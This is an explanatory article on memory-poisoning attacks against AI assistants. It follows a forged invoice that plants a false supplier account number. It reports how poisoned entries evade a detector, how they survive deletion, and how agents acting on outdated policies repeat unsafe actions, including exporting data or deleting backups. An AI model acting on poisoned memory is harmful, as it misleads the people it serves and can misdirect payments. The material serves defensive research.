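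In the experiment, five planted documents were each rewritten in five ways. Of the 25 versions, 11 fell below the detector's threshold and lost their effect, and the paper reports that none fell below it and stayed effective. Its averages are hard to reconcile with that last claim. The five versions aimed at a single agent lost 1.333 points on average. If no document started above 1.544, the highest reported score, all five must have ended below the threshold, but the paper counts the attack as defeated in only four. Unless the fifth document never worked, it seems to have evaded the detector while remaining at least partly effective.

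The scores are also doubtful, because the average cosine distance between three queries can't exceed 1.5. The researchers must have calculated something different from the published formula. The detector may still be useful for finding documents with unusually broad influence, but the theorem doesn't show that it resists evasion.

### Why deleting the entry isn't enough

Suppose the firm finds the 9052 entry and deletes it. The false number could still survive or return in several ways.

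- **The source is still there.** In a test reported by *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted a travel itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed that it had gone. After 11 minutes without activity, an entry reappeared, because the assistant still had the source text and the conversation. The forged invoice could return in the same way if it stays in the firm's document archive.
- **Other entries repeat it.** The assistant may have saved a summary of the invoice or a note about the June payment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a study of attacks that work through saved procedures, in which 80.0% still worked after the deletion of the original poisoned records.
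- **The true entry is still marked invalid.** Some systems mark 4417 as outdated when 9052 arrives. Zep explains that deleting the newer claim from its system doesn't reverse this, so someone has to restore the old fact explicitly.

*MemCut* (2026) tested how much related entries can reveal, using private facts rather than planted ones. After the statements that disclosed a fact were deleted, a model could still recover the fact from the remaining related entries 85% to 99% of the time.

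An agent's notes about its own actions can be especially persistent. In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments, an agent acted on an outdated policy, and the software saved a note of that decision as a new record. Later agents repeated the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs, even though a filter hid the outdated policy. When Graphiti's normal extraction process handled the notes instead, it kept 6.1% of them as current records, and later agents repeated the unsafe action in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

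### Repairing what the entry affected

Until recently, researchers had paid little attention to repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to restore an earlier state, and that none reported how well recovery worked after corruption.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a known faulty memory and uses the agent's records to trace every claim, action and later memory that depended on it. The method deletes the faulty memory, keeps anything that has independent support, and quarantines unsupported entries derived from the faulty memory. It then repeats only the steps needed to correct the answer.

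The researchers tested this on 150 cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, 42 of which had poisoned memories. The table gives percentages except in the last column. "Failed again" is the share of corrected cases that went wrong when the researchers repeated the request with the repaired memory.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Failed again | Genuine memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
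| Clear the whole memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0 | 43.1 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies, repeat selected steps | 85.3 | 26.6 | 100 | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, repeat nearly all steps | 84.0 | 7.1 | 100 | 24.0 |

Clearing the memory worked poorly because it also removed genuine memories, which the right answer usually depended on. Repeating only selected steps used far fewer model calls, but more than a quarter of the corrected failures came back. For payments, repeating every step is probably worth the extra calls.

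The test provides little evidence on how well the method cleans up derived memories. Of the 143 it considered, 141 had independent support, and it quarantined none. The support rule is also lenient, since any memory that nobody has identified as faulty counts as trusted. A second planted entry could therefore keep a false note in use. Repairing the memory also cannot reverse a payment already sent to 9052.

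The order of repair matters if the assistant stays in use. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws everything derived from the bad entry, then restores corrected versions once they pass validation. Otherwise, the assistant could act on a false summary before the repair is finished.

Asking an agent to clean its own memory is riskier. In MemSecBench, published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean their poisoned memories without identifying the planted content. The agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required genuine memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. When both used GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of cases correctly and Hermes only 24.0%.

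The firm could instead restore a copy of the memory from before the forged invoice arrived. This removes derived notes without the firm having to trace them, but it also removes everything genuine the assistant has learned since March. If each entry has a reliable date and source, the firm can list what it would lose and put back the parts it trusts.

Another option is to remove everything from a suspect source. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memories, reports a comparison of seven recovery methods on 30 planted entries. Each method received one score from 0 to 1 for removing the planted content, keeping useful memories and preventing the content's return. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while content filters scored 0.036. At the firm, however, this rule would also delete every honest email from a supplier.

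### Do systems respect the mark "invalid"?

Marking an outdated fact as invalid protects the assistant only if searches leave it out, and Murshed found that Graphiti's default search didn't. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues tested five memory systems for the same problem. They gave each system an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it, covering nine scenarios such as exporting personal data or deleting backups.

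The researchers entered the policies in two ways. In one, the system read ordinary text and had to notice on its own that a policy had changed. In the other, they entered the old policy already marked as revoked.

| System | Changes noticed in ordinary text (of 9) | Result when the old policy was already marked |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 4 | Search returned it first |
| Mem0 | 0 | Search hid it by default, but returned it first after a change to one setting |
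| LangMem | 0 | The system deleted it |
| cognee | 0 | The system deleted it |
| Zep | 6 | Not tested, because the system has no way to enter a marked fact |

The community edition of Zep recorded the changes it detected, but its search results didn't show which policies were invalid, so an application couldn't filter them out. The company's article describes date filters in its current service that could exclude them.

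Each of nine models then chose an action ten times per scenario. With Graphiti, and with Mem0 after the change of setting, they followed the old policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was old. A filter that removed marked policies before the models read them lowered the rate to zero.

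The filter has to cover every agent that reads the memory. When an agent had acted on the old policy, a reviewing agent that searched the same memory without a filter chose the same unsafe action 96.3% of the time, so its agreement was no evidence that the action was right.

The firm needs to check that the expiry marks are on the right facts before enforcing them, because Fei and colleagues got Graphiti to mark true facts as expired. Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictions between unmarked facts and withholds the older one, which here would be 4417.

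### Deletion or quarantine

Quarantining a suspect entry is usually a better first response than deleting it, because the firm can reverse a quarantine. If the bookkeeper phones Harrow Timber and learns that 9052 is genuine, the firm can restore the entry to the assistant's memory. Most alarms may be false, so deleting every flagged entry could remove far more true facts than planted ones.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. The entry may show when the invoice arrived, which email it came from and what the assistant derived from it. The firm needs these details to find out whether the thief also sent invoices in other suppliers' names. Zep's article recommends quarantining the source, tracing what came from it and checking that good memories have survived the repair.

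Quarantine works only if the assistant can't retrieve the entry, and Shen and colleagues' results show that marking the entry may not be enough to prevent this. Moving it to a separate store that the assistant can't search is safer. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually reducing the weight of suspect memories, but this is weaker protection because the false number needs to come up only once, when a payment is due, to cause harm.

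Keeping the evidence can conflict with a duty to erase personal data, and *Always-On Agents* notes that a record nobody can alter makes deletion impossible. The firm could keep the quarantined entry until the investigation ends, then delete it and any copies and summaries. It should ask the assistant for Harrow Timber's account number again after the background processes have run, because the system could recreate the entry from the invoice after an earlier check.
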